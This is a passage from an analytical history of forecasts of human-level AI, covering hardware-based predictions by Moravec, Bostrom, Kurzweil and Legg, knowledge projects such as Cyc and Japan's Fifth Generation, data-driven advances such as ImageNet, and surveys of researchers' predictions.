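| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The requirement rose twice. In the mid-1980s Moravec stopped counting the brain's switching operations and started from the retina, whose function he could compare with working programs. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gives the final version. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image, and the retina makes a million such detections ten times a second:

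100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and obtained 10^14. His earlier figure of 10^13 came from scaling by the number of neurons. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This choice greatly affects the estimate. The same chapter gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, and scaling by those counts would yield only 10^12.

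Most of the delay came from the smaller budget. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, the hundredfold rise in the requirement adds ten years. Cutting the budget from about $3 billion to $1,000, a factor of three million, adds another 32 years. Together these changes move the date from the mid-1980s to the late 2020s. The estimate in the 1976 essay was even more optimistic than Moravec remembered, since it put the price of the machine at a million dollars.

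In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. But he also pointed out that what one robot learns can be copied to every other robot, so big computers "at the factory" could process large training sets and pass the results on to cheaper machines. A developer who can sell millions of copies therefore has good reason to spend far more than $1,000 on the original, and AI companies have since done so on an enormous scale.

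### AI programs at one million instructions per second

If computing power was the binding constraint on AI, progress should have been slow when the computers used for AI did not improve and fast when they did. Moravec thought history had provided a rough test of this. Between 1960 and 1990, the power of computers in general grew 100,000-fold, but AI programs continued to run at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) because research budgets fell as fast as computer prices. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years, programs became able to read print and transcribe speech, and computers steered vehicles over long distances.

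Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the period, and chess programs improved steadily for forty years while the rest of the field seemed to stall. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that the machines could explore. This is good evidence that computing power was the main thing that limited progress in chess, but weaker evidence about skills that, unlike chess, depend on knowledge of the world.

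In speech recognition, data and computing power grew together. In 1992, Carnegie Mellon University's Sphinx II could transcribe speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special-purpose circuits, and it had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. This history doesn't show how well the same computers would have done with a tenth of the recordings.

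Moravec thought that learning became important because computers had become faster. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were small enough for a person to tune by hand. At 100 MIPS, they had so many adjustable settings that a learning program could tune them better. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later used cases like these to argue more generally for methods that exploit growing computing power. Moravec expected large training sets, but he did not estimate how large they would have to be or say who would supply them.

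### Solomonoff, Vinge and Bostrom

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, expected theory to take longer than hardware. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million and that the price would halve every four years. Using it well would require a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. He allowed another five or ten years for machines that could improve themselves and read almost any English text, and a few more for human-level problem solving in fields such as mathematics and science. With the 2-to-25-year range for the theory, his estimates put human-level ability in those fields between about 1995 and 2025.

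Solomonoff thought programmers could never write down all the ways context changes the meaning of a word, so a machine would have to learn them as a child does. He expected that once it could read, its abilities would grow very rapidly by drawing on the world's electronic databases. He did not say how much text the machine would need, and he expected the general theory to come first. In practice, developers trained machines on enormous amounts of text without such a theory.

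In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought the machines would probably need to be substantially more powerful than a brain before anyone succeeded. His argument for the dates did not include an estimate of training data.

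Vinge also described a 1992 workshop at which researchers disagreed widely about how much computing power would match the brain's. One minority thought that the largest computers of the time were within a factor of a thousand. Most agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap takes 15 years to close and a gap of ten billion takes 50, so a ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain changes the date by only 35 years.

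The philosopher Nick Bostrom dealt with this uncertainty by giving a range. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as the lower end. For the upper end he assumed that a simulation would have to reproduce every neuron:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10^17.

The product is closer to 2.5 × 10^17, but he was working in powers of ten. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines.

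Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience. His "wild guess" was that about fifteen years of research would reveal enough of the brain's basic principles to imitate them on a computer. He also wrote that a brain-like network would need rich sensory input, which he thought cameras, microphones and touch sensors could easily provide. A camera can supply unlimited pictures, but not labels for what they show or feedback on whether an action was good. Bostrom noticed this difficulty when he discussed backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. It requires an error signal for each output, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few specialized tasks.

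Bostrom also underestimated backpropagation, which he thought worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Developers have since used it to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Text provides a plentiful error signal for this training, because the next word shows whether the network's prediction was right. Bostrom was too optimistic, however, about how easily a machine could get useful data from its senses.

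### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by about 2020 and machines to pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) uses a slightly lower estimate of 10^16 and gives the same two dates. Kurzweil expected brain scans to reveal how the brain's software works. He also imagined that computers would have read all the available literature by 2029. He thus foresaw the main source of training data, but he treated reading more as something capable machines would do than as the way they would become capable.

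In 2009, the year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, Shane Legg predicted that human-level AI would arrive between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036, as Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*. He started from the prediction that computers capable of 10^18 operations per second would be common by 2020. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language instead of having them programmed in. No single system of that kind existed by the end of 2019.

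Legg reportedly expected the quantity of data to grow exponentially, as well as computing power. That would make him unusual among these forecasters, although predicting that data will grow is different from estimating how much a machine needs. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked him whether the need for trillions of tokens was a fatal flaw of language models, and Legg said it was not. He thought the models lacked something like the brain's episodic memory, which lets a person learn a specific fact after encountering it once, and that a new design would have to provide it. So he expected better architecture, more than additional data, to fix the poor sample efficiency. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports his more recent forecast of a 50% chance that, by 2028, an agent will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people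 typically perform.

### Predicted and actual hardware

Several of these forecasts named a computing speed and a date, and some named a price.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10^12 for $1 million | 1986 | The fastest supercomputer reached 1.5 × 10^12 in 1997 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for about $1,000 | Before 2030 | A $1,999 graphics card reached it in January 2025 |
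| Bostrom, lower figure | 10^14 in a top supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10^17 in a top supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 for $1,000 | About 2020 | The same graphics card reached about a hundredth of this in 2025 |
| Legg, 2009 | 10^18, commonplace | 2020 | The first supercomputer reached it in 2022 |

Moravec's 1976 forecast was far too optimistic. Bostrom noted that a supercomputer of 3 × 10^12 operations per second, on order in 1997, cost $94 million. Moravec's second forecast, that a machine built with the effort of a weapons laboratory would take about 20 years, was much better. The fastest computer in 1997 belonged to an American weapons laboratory.

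Moravec's final forecast was very accurate. The card in the table is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that performs up to 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Consumer prices in the United States had nearly doubled since 1998, so its $1,999 price was equal to roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Computing power per dollar had doubled about every 18 months since the 500-MIPS machines of 1998. That is slower than the yearly doubling Moravec saw in the late 1990s, but he had allowed enough time for the slower pace.

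The result depends on what counts as a computer. A graphics card reaches its top speed only on work that it can split into thousands of identical streams, such as neural networks or the edge detections in Moravec's calculation. A sixteen-core desktop processor can run any program efficiently, but it executes perhaps 3 × 10^11 instructions a second, about 1/300 of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

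The memory forecast was less accurate. Moravec estimated that the brain holds about 100 million megabytes, and he expected computers to keep having about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, as they had throughout their history. The card has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain. The shortfall matters because the largest language models do not fit in the memory of a single card.

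Solomonoff's forecast came close because two errors cancelled out. At the mid-1980s workstation price of about $10,000 per MIPS, his $10 million would have bought 10^9 operations per second, which is what Moravec assigned to the retina alone. Moravec's figure for the whole brain was 100,000 times higher, at 10^14. But Solomonoff also expected prices to halve every four years, and they halved about every 17 months. He forecast that brain-equivalent hardware would cost $10,000 in 2025, when 10^14 operations per second cost about $2,000.

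### Whether ability arrived with the hardware

Bostrom's lower figure allowed an early test of whether human-level AI would follow once the hardware existed. In October 2005, after IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, he wrote in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 he again reported no major breakthrough and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. However, Blue Gene/L belonged to a weapons laboratory, and Bostrom had allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get similar machines.

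Evidence since then has been more favourable to these forecasts. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks when given a few examples in its instructions. Gwern, a writer on AI, regards it as the decisive public evidence that the world described by Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil had arrived. Moravec had forecast suitable computers for the 2020s, and Legg's most likely year for human-level AI was 2025. By December 2026 AI systems had matched or passed people at much intellectual work, though not all of it. Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil did much better than AI's founders, whose dates were wrong by decades, because they took computing power into account.

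The success of these forecasts with dates is good evidence that computing power was necessary, but weaker evidence that it was sufficient. A graphics card that performs 10^14 operations per second has no intellectual abilities until someone loads a trained model onto it. Moravec and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a brain-sized network, not the total computation needed to train one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has also objected that a machine need not use computing power the way a brain does, so the amount the brain uses may be a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

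Training also took far more data than any of the calculations included. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, most from web pages that people had written for other purposes. The web grew over the same decades that computing became cheap, so a forecaster who tracked only hardware could get the date about right without noticing that a second input had become available. If people had put far less of their writing online, the same chips might have arrived on schedule but produced much less capable language models.

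The order in which machines acquired skills also suggests that data mattered. In his 1998 paper, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century. By 2023, language models could hold a conversation on almost any subject, but no robot could reliably tidy an ordinary kitchen. Computing power alone does not explain why conversation came so long before manual skills. Part of the reason is probably that people had left trillions of words online for machines to learn from, but no comparable record of how they use their hands.

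## Projects that treated knowledge as the missing ingredient

While Moravec was working out how much faster computers had to become, other researchers had decided that machines mainly lacked knowledge, and several large projects then tried to supply it. These projects are stronger evidence of what researchers believed than published forecasts are, because people spent years and a great deal of money acting on that belief.

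### Minsky's estimate and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, if properly organized, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He told unconvinced readers to multiply the figures by ten. On this view, much of the work was clerical, and a hundred people who each wrote down ten items a day would produce a million in about four years.

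Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to a similar view by building programs such as Dendral, which worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) shows how chemical knowledge narrowed Dendral's search for the structure of a 64-atom compound. Geometry alone allowed about 43 million structures. The rules of chemical bonding reduced these to 15 million, and knowledge of mass spectra and chemical principles reduced them to about 1.1 million. Rules of thumb for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left a single structure. A computer 43 million times faster could have searched all the candidates, but in 1965 it was much easier to ask chemists how they identified structures.

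Programs like Dendral, which became known as expert systems, store a specialist's knowledge as "if this, then that" rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that many useful jobs were so narrow that 50 to 1,000 rules would make a program competent at them, and that the same number again would take it most of the way to expert level.

Feigenbaum called the difficulty of obtaining these rules the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A programmer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran the program on real cases. When it made a mistake, the specialist explained what was wrong and the programmer corrected the rules. They couldn't start with a complete list because specialists had never put most of their rules into words. The pace therefore depended on the time of two highly paid people, and a faster computer saved little of that time. Most of the work also had to be redone for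 each new task, since rules for diagnosing infections don't help with scheduling a factory.

Expert systems could still be very profitable. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computer orders, was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. It had fewer than 800 rules in 1980 and more than 3,000 in 1984. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, argued that expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming methods that had become practical as computers got cheaper. If they were right, such systems were limited mainly by computing power until it became cheap, and then by the supply of rules.

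### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers designed to reason with stored knowledge. It ran from 1982 to 1992. Its planners wanted machines that could perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, where an inference is one step of reasoning from a rule. A typical workstation of the time managed about 100,000. According to *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, the planners also wanted the machines to handle tens of thousands of rules and 100 million objects.

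The engineers reached the lower end of the speed target. By 1992 they had built machines with hundreds of processors that performed more than 100 million inferences a second, and had written programs for them that proved theorems, compared proteins and reasoned about legal cases. But nobody filled the machines with general knowledge on the planned scale. The project had cost more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million. Few people used its special-purpose computers, partly because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap.

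Inference had become a thousand times faster without making machines much more intelligent, as we would expect if Feigenbaum was right about the bottleneck. This is only weak evidence for his view, because the machines would also have disappointed if logical rules were the wrong way to represent knowledge. The project also did not test a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful systems for narrow tasks.

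### Why Lenat started Cyc

The United States responded to the Japanese plan by forming a research consortium called MCC. In 1984 Douglas Lenat left a post at Stanford to start Cyc, a project at MCC named after the word "encyclopedia". He intended to give a computer the common sense that every adult has.

Lenat's work on his own learning programs had convinced him that machines lacked knowledge of the world. In the 1970s he wrote AM, which started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, then ran out of worthwhile things to try. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. It ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields before it also stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected computer time to be the limit, but they concluded that Eurisko had stalled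 because it had too little knowledge of the world.

They inferred that learning could not supply the first large stock of knowledge, because a program that knows little also learns little. They listed several alternatives as wishful thinking, including the hope that everything would work "if only our neural net were big enough". They made an exception for tasks with a fixed standard, such as beating every human at chess or recognizing speech in real time, where a large enough speedup might solve the problem without more knowledge. This proved correct for chess ten years later.

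Expert systems also lacked everyday knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Programs that processed language needed everyday knowledge too. In "the box is in the pen", the pen must be an enclosure for animals, but a reader can tell this only by knowing the usual sizes of boxes and pens.

Lenat thought machines could not get commonsense facts from books. Lenat (1995) gave the examples that you have to be awake to eat and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. He argued that even children's encyclopedias were unlikely to include such statements, because readers would find them confusing or insulting. If he was right, a larger collection of books would not have helped, and someone would have to write the facts down for the machines.

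The staff of Cyc went through encyclopedia articles and recorded what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) discusses the sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To infer this, a program must know that people have to be alive to hear news, that they live for one continuous period, and that news of famous people spreads, especially to their rivals.

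### The estimates of size, labour and time

Lenat and colleagues based their first estimate of the labour on a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, most of them a single paragraph. They assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day:

30,000 paragraphs ÷ 200 working days a year = 150 person-years.

The plan depended on eventually running out of unstated facts to add. In the autumn of 1985, an average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles, the rate would fall to one new entry for every ten articles.

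By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the job to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They thought that everything people know would fit into fewer than a million frames, each of which is a record of one concept and its properties. Three estimates seemed to agree:

- The encyclopedia had 30,000 articles, and at 30 frames per article it would need 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project planned for 200,000 words, with a frame for each word in each of a few languages.
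- Minsky supposed that a person stores four new items an hour from birth to adulthood, which over 200,000 hours comes to 800,000.

The agreement between these estimates is less impressive than it looks. The articles and words can be counted in books, but the number of frames needed for each was a guess. Minsky's calculation counts every hour of the day and night, since 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that counting the brain's synapses would give a much larger figure, but set it aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. They also thought 20% to 50% of the total would be enough.

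They then forecast that after about ten years of people entering knowledge by hand, Cyc would know enough to learn faster by reading. After about ten more years, its knowledge would be as broad and deep as a person's, and it would then do its own research. Counting from 1984, that meant human-level knowledge in about 2004, although they held this part of their view less firmly than the rest. Lenat later wrote that people could teach the finished system in the usual ways, with graded readings and thought-provoking questions. Turing had imagined much the same education for his child machine.

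### What Cyc achieved

The totals in this table come from the summary of Yuxi Liu's history of the project, as quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025).

| | Estimate in 1987 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 1 million frames | About 30 million assertions |
| Labour | 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
| Ability | Learning by reading after about ten years | No independent learning by reading after forty |

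The 2,000 person-years are two thirds of what Turing's sixty programmers would have needed for their fifty-year task.

Lenat's estimate of the requirement rose as the knowledge base grew. In 1991 he expected Cyc to learn more readily by reading than by hand entry once it had about 10 million facts, which he thought would happen in 1994 or 1995. In 2001, when Cyc had 1.5 million assertions, he predicted that it would have 100 million by 2007 and would then know as much as a typical person. Facts and assertions are different units from the frames of 1987, but even if a frame takes thirty assertions to fill, 30 million assertions would fill a million frames, twice as many as Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought would be enough. Cyc therefore had enough knowledge by the original standard, but it did not gain the ability to learn by reading, so the premise that this much knowledge would be sufficient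 failed.

Reading remained the main obstacle. *A Prototype System that Learns by Reading Simplified Texts* (Forbus, Riesbeck and colleagues, 2007) describes another group's program, which could add to its knowledge base only from text in simplified English. In 2016 Lenat said that Cyc was largely done and that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, for which the developers still had to add specialist information to the knowledge base. This was an expert system with a much larger stock of general knowledge behind it. In a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, Lenat wrote that people still checked every new entry by hand. He also acknowledged that chatbots were often better than Cyc at understanding English.

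Outsiders could never judge Cyc properly. In 2015, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it contained or could do. Cyc may therefore have had better common sense than its reputation suggested. It is much less likely that Cyc could learn from ordinary books, since Lenat would have had every reason to demonstrate that ability.

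### Knowledge from examples

Lenat bet that machines lacked broad knowledge of the world and that people should write it in by hand. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly accepted the first idea but treated how to encode the knowledge as a separate question. By then, other researchers had spent two decades having machines acquire knowledge from examples.

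In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill, researchers at Microsoft, measured how much extra text could improve a simple program that chose between commonly confused words, such as "principal" and "principle". Nobody had to label the examples, because edited text already contains the right word. Researchers had usually trained such programs on a million words or less. Banko and Brill tried four learning methods on up to a billion words, and all four were still improving at the largest size. A thousand times more text made much more difference than the choice of method. The pair suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between developing algorithms and collecting text.

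The experiment was good evidence that a shortage of examples had been holding back performance on the task. But processing a billion words also took more computing than processing a million, and the experiment compared data with algorithms, so it did not separate the effect of more data from that of more computing power.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a great deal of data do better than elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and machine translation had advanced sooner than other language tasks because people already produced transcripts and translations for their own purposes. But hardly anyone does tasks such as marking the grammar of a sentence unless a researcher pays for it.

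Lenat and Feigenbaum had accused their colleagues of "physics-envy", the wish to explain intelligence with a few elegant equations. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira similarly thought that human language was too complicated for an elegant theory. Lenat had his staff write the complications down, while the Google researchers wanted programs to learn them from text that millions of people had already written.

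Language models later tested Lenat's bets much more directly. He had considered puzzles called Winograd schemas a good measure of real understanding. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, only knowledge of the world shows that "it" is the trophy. In 2020 GPT-3 solved 88% of a standard set of 273 such puzzles without training for the task. Some of the puzzles had appeared in its training text, but it did only slightly worse on the others.

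This result supports Lenat's view that machines lacked broad knowledge, but not his view that text left out the necessary facts. Writers seldom state that people must be awake to eat, but they often describe characters who wake up and have breakfast. A model that learns to predict the next word can learn this pattern without reading the rule. GPT-3 also learned from far more material than Cyc's staff could write. If an assertion takes about ten tokens to express, Cyc's 30 million assertions come to 300 million tokens, a thousandth of what GPT-3 learned from.

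Marcus argued in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023* that AI still had to achieve Lenat's goal of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense, because the systems of the time lacked it despite their apparent success. His objection concerned the quality of what those systems had learned, but it doesn't justify the plan of writing the knowledge by hand, which had produced no better system by then.

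The plan made more sense in 1987 than it does in hindsight. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that hand-crafting was still the fastest way to get knowledge into a program "in the 80's", and they were probably right. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of the time, would have needed about five million years to do that at its peak speed of about two billion operations a second. Little of the text needed to train such a model existed in electronic form either. AI companies still use hand-written knowledge. They pay experts for demonstrations of their work, but use these to train models instead of storing them as rules.

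### ImageNet and the result of 2012

Image recognition is a cleaner case because the data arrived before anyone had a method that could make full use of it. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web that grew to about 14 million pictures in 22,000 categories. The categories came from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words that researchers at Princeton had compiled by hand. Tens of thousands of paid online workers then checked whether each picture matched its label. People still supplied the knowledge, but a worker could judge a photograph of a dog in a second or two without having to explain how to recognize one.

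From 2010 an annual competition used 1.2 million of the pictures, in 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per picture, and the judges counted an error if all five were wrong. The winning program had an error rate of 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet had an error rate of 15%, and the second-best entry had 26%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

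Data alone had not been enough, since competitors had worked with the same kind of training set for two years before AlexNet and made little progress. Computing power alone would not have been enough either. AlexNet had so many adjustable numbers that it tended to memorize its training pictures, so its developers had to create extra examples by shifting and mirroring the images. Adding two versions first trained on a larger part of ImageNet lowered the error from 16.4% to 15.3%. The developers expected both faster chips and bigger datasets to improve the results further.

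The network's design mattered too, but its main elements dated from the 1980s. A million labelled pictures and enough computing power to learn from them had only recently become available to a graduate student.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that such successes were really due to computing power. In his account, researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. But progress eventually levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a more general method, based on search or learning, that keeps improving as computers get cheaper. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook programs that contained human knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract.

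Cyc fits this pattern well, although Sutton's essay does not discuss it. The history is strong evidence against relying on hand-written knowledge, but weaker evidence that computing power was the only scarce input, because the training material in Sutton's examples came from different sources.

In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program can play against itself and produce as many graded games as its computers allow. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, mastered Go this way without studying any human games. In those games, computing power can replace human data. The statistical speech recognizers, however, learned from recordings, and the vision programs learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled. Without those labels, AlexNet could not have learned which pictures people call a "terrier", however much computing power it had. The roboticist Rodney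 Brooks made a similar objection in his reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), pointing out that image recognition still relied on people to design the networks and label the data.

Language models are harder to reconcile with Sutton's argument. They use enormous computing power, as he recommended, but they learn mainly from what people have written. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that it was an interesting question whether they were an instance of the bitter lesson, because they were also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, since those systems would not be limited by the amount of text on the internet.

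## Collections of predictions, surveys of researchers and scored forecasts

Turing, Moravec and Lenat gave reasons for their predicted dates. Most people who predict human-level AI give little reasoning, but there are enough of their predictions to study statistically. Researchers have collected published predictions, surveyed AI researchers about dates, and checked recent short-term forecasts against results. This evidence is weaker than both sides of the debate about AI hype tend to assume, and only one series of surveys included questions about which inputs progress depended on.

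### Collections of published predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had found in the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of them included a date for human-level AI, 62 from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts. Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

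People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In the collection that Armstrong and Sotala analyzed, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped, and suspected that recent predictions suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death, so they rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

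This is good evidence that the experts had no special insight, but it only weakly suggests that their dates were wrong. Two people can say "twenty years" for different reasons, and that estimate is sometimes a good one. For example, someone who said in 2012 that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting 2027 to 2037, which looks reasonable in December 2026.

Armstrong and Sotala thought the experts did badly because they got no feedback. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait that long to check the prediction, while a weather forecaster can check the next day. They also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from progress by "insight", which takes an unexpected idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Many of the predictions were of a type they called "Moore's law hence AI", in which human-level AI arrives once computers match some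 property of the brain. Anyone making such a prediction is treating the whole problem as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that forecasters had often not shown that no new insight was necessary.

The predictions in such collections are also less independent than they look. Muehlhauser sorted 65 predictions from a collection that grew out of the same institute's search, and found that 46 came from three groups. The field's founders made five, futurists who talked to one another on the same few mailing lists from the 1990s made 18, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 produced 23. If members of a group borrow one another's dates, 18 predictions may contain little more information than two or three. The searchers belonged to the same social circles, so they may have missed predictions by people elsewhere.

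Only three predictions in the collection date from between 1971 and 1992, so the collection gives little support to the idea that researchers promised human-level AI in every decade. All three, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, treated computing power as the scarce input and extrapolated it to the level of the brain.

### Surveys of researchers, 1972 to 2024

A survey avoids some of this bias, because the researcher chooses whom to ask. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group was right, since human-level AI had not arrived by 2022. The survey is a useful correction to the founders' confident predictions, although the sample was small and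 nobody asked how sure the respondents were.

Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until 2005. The best-known of the next generation is by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who in 2012 and 2013 asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance. The mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pull up an average. The median was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2048 among those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Many people in the four groups had a special interest in the subject, so the overall median depends on how many people with and without that interest replied.

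The October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was the third of four that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run among authors at leading conferences. In all four, the target was machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's target. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

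| Round | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | Years ahead | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the date by which surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 19 years earlier. It would have moved eight years later if they had always placed human-level AI the same number of years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this supposed habit "moving horizon" bias and notes that the evidence for it comes from a limited dataset. The surveys are evidence against it, at least for recent years. Nearly all the movement came after the summer 2022 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March, so researchers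 were probably reacting to what they had seen AI do.

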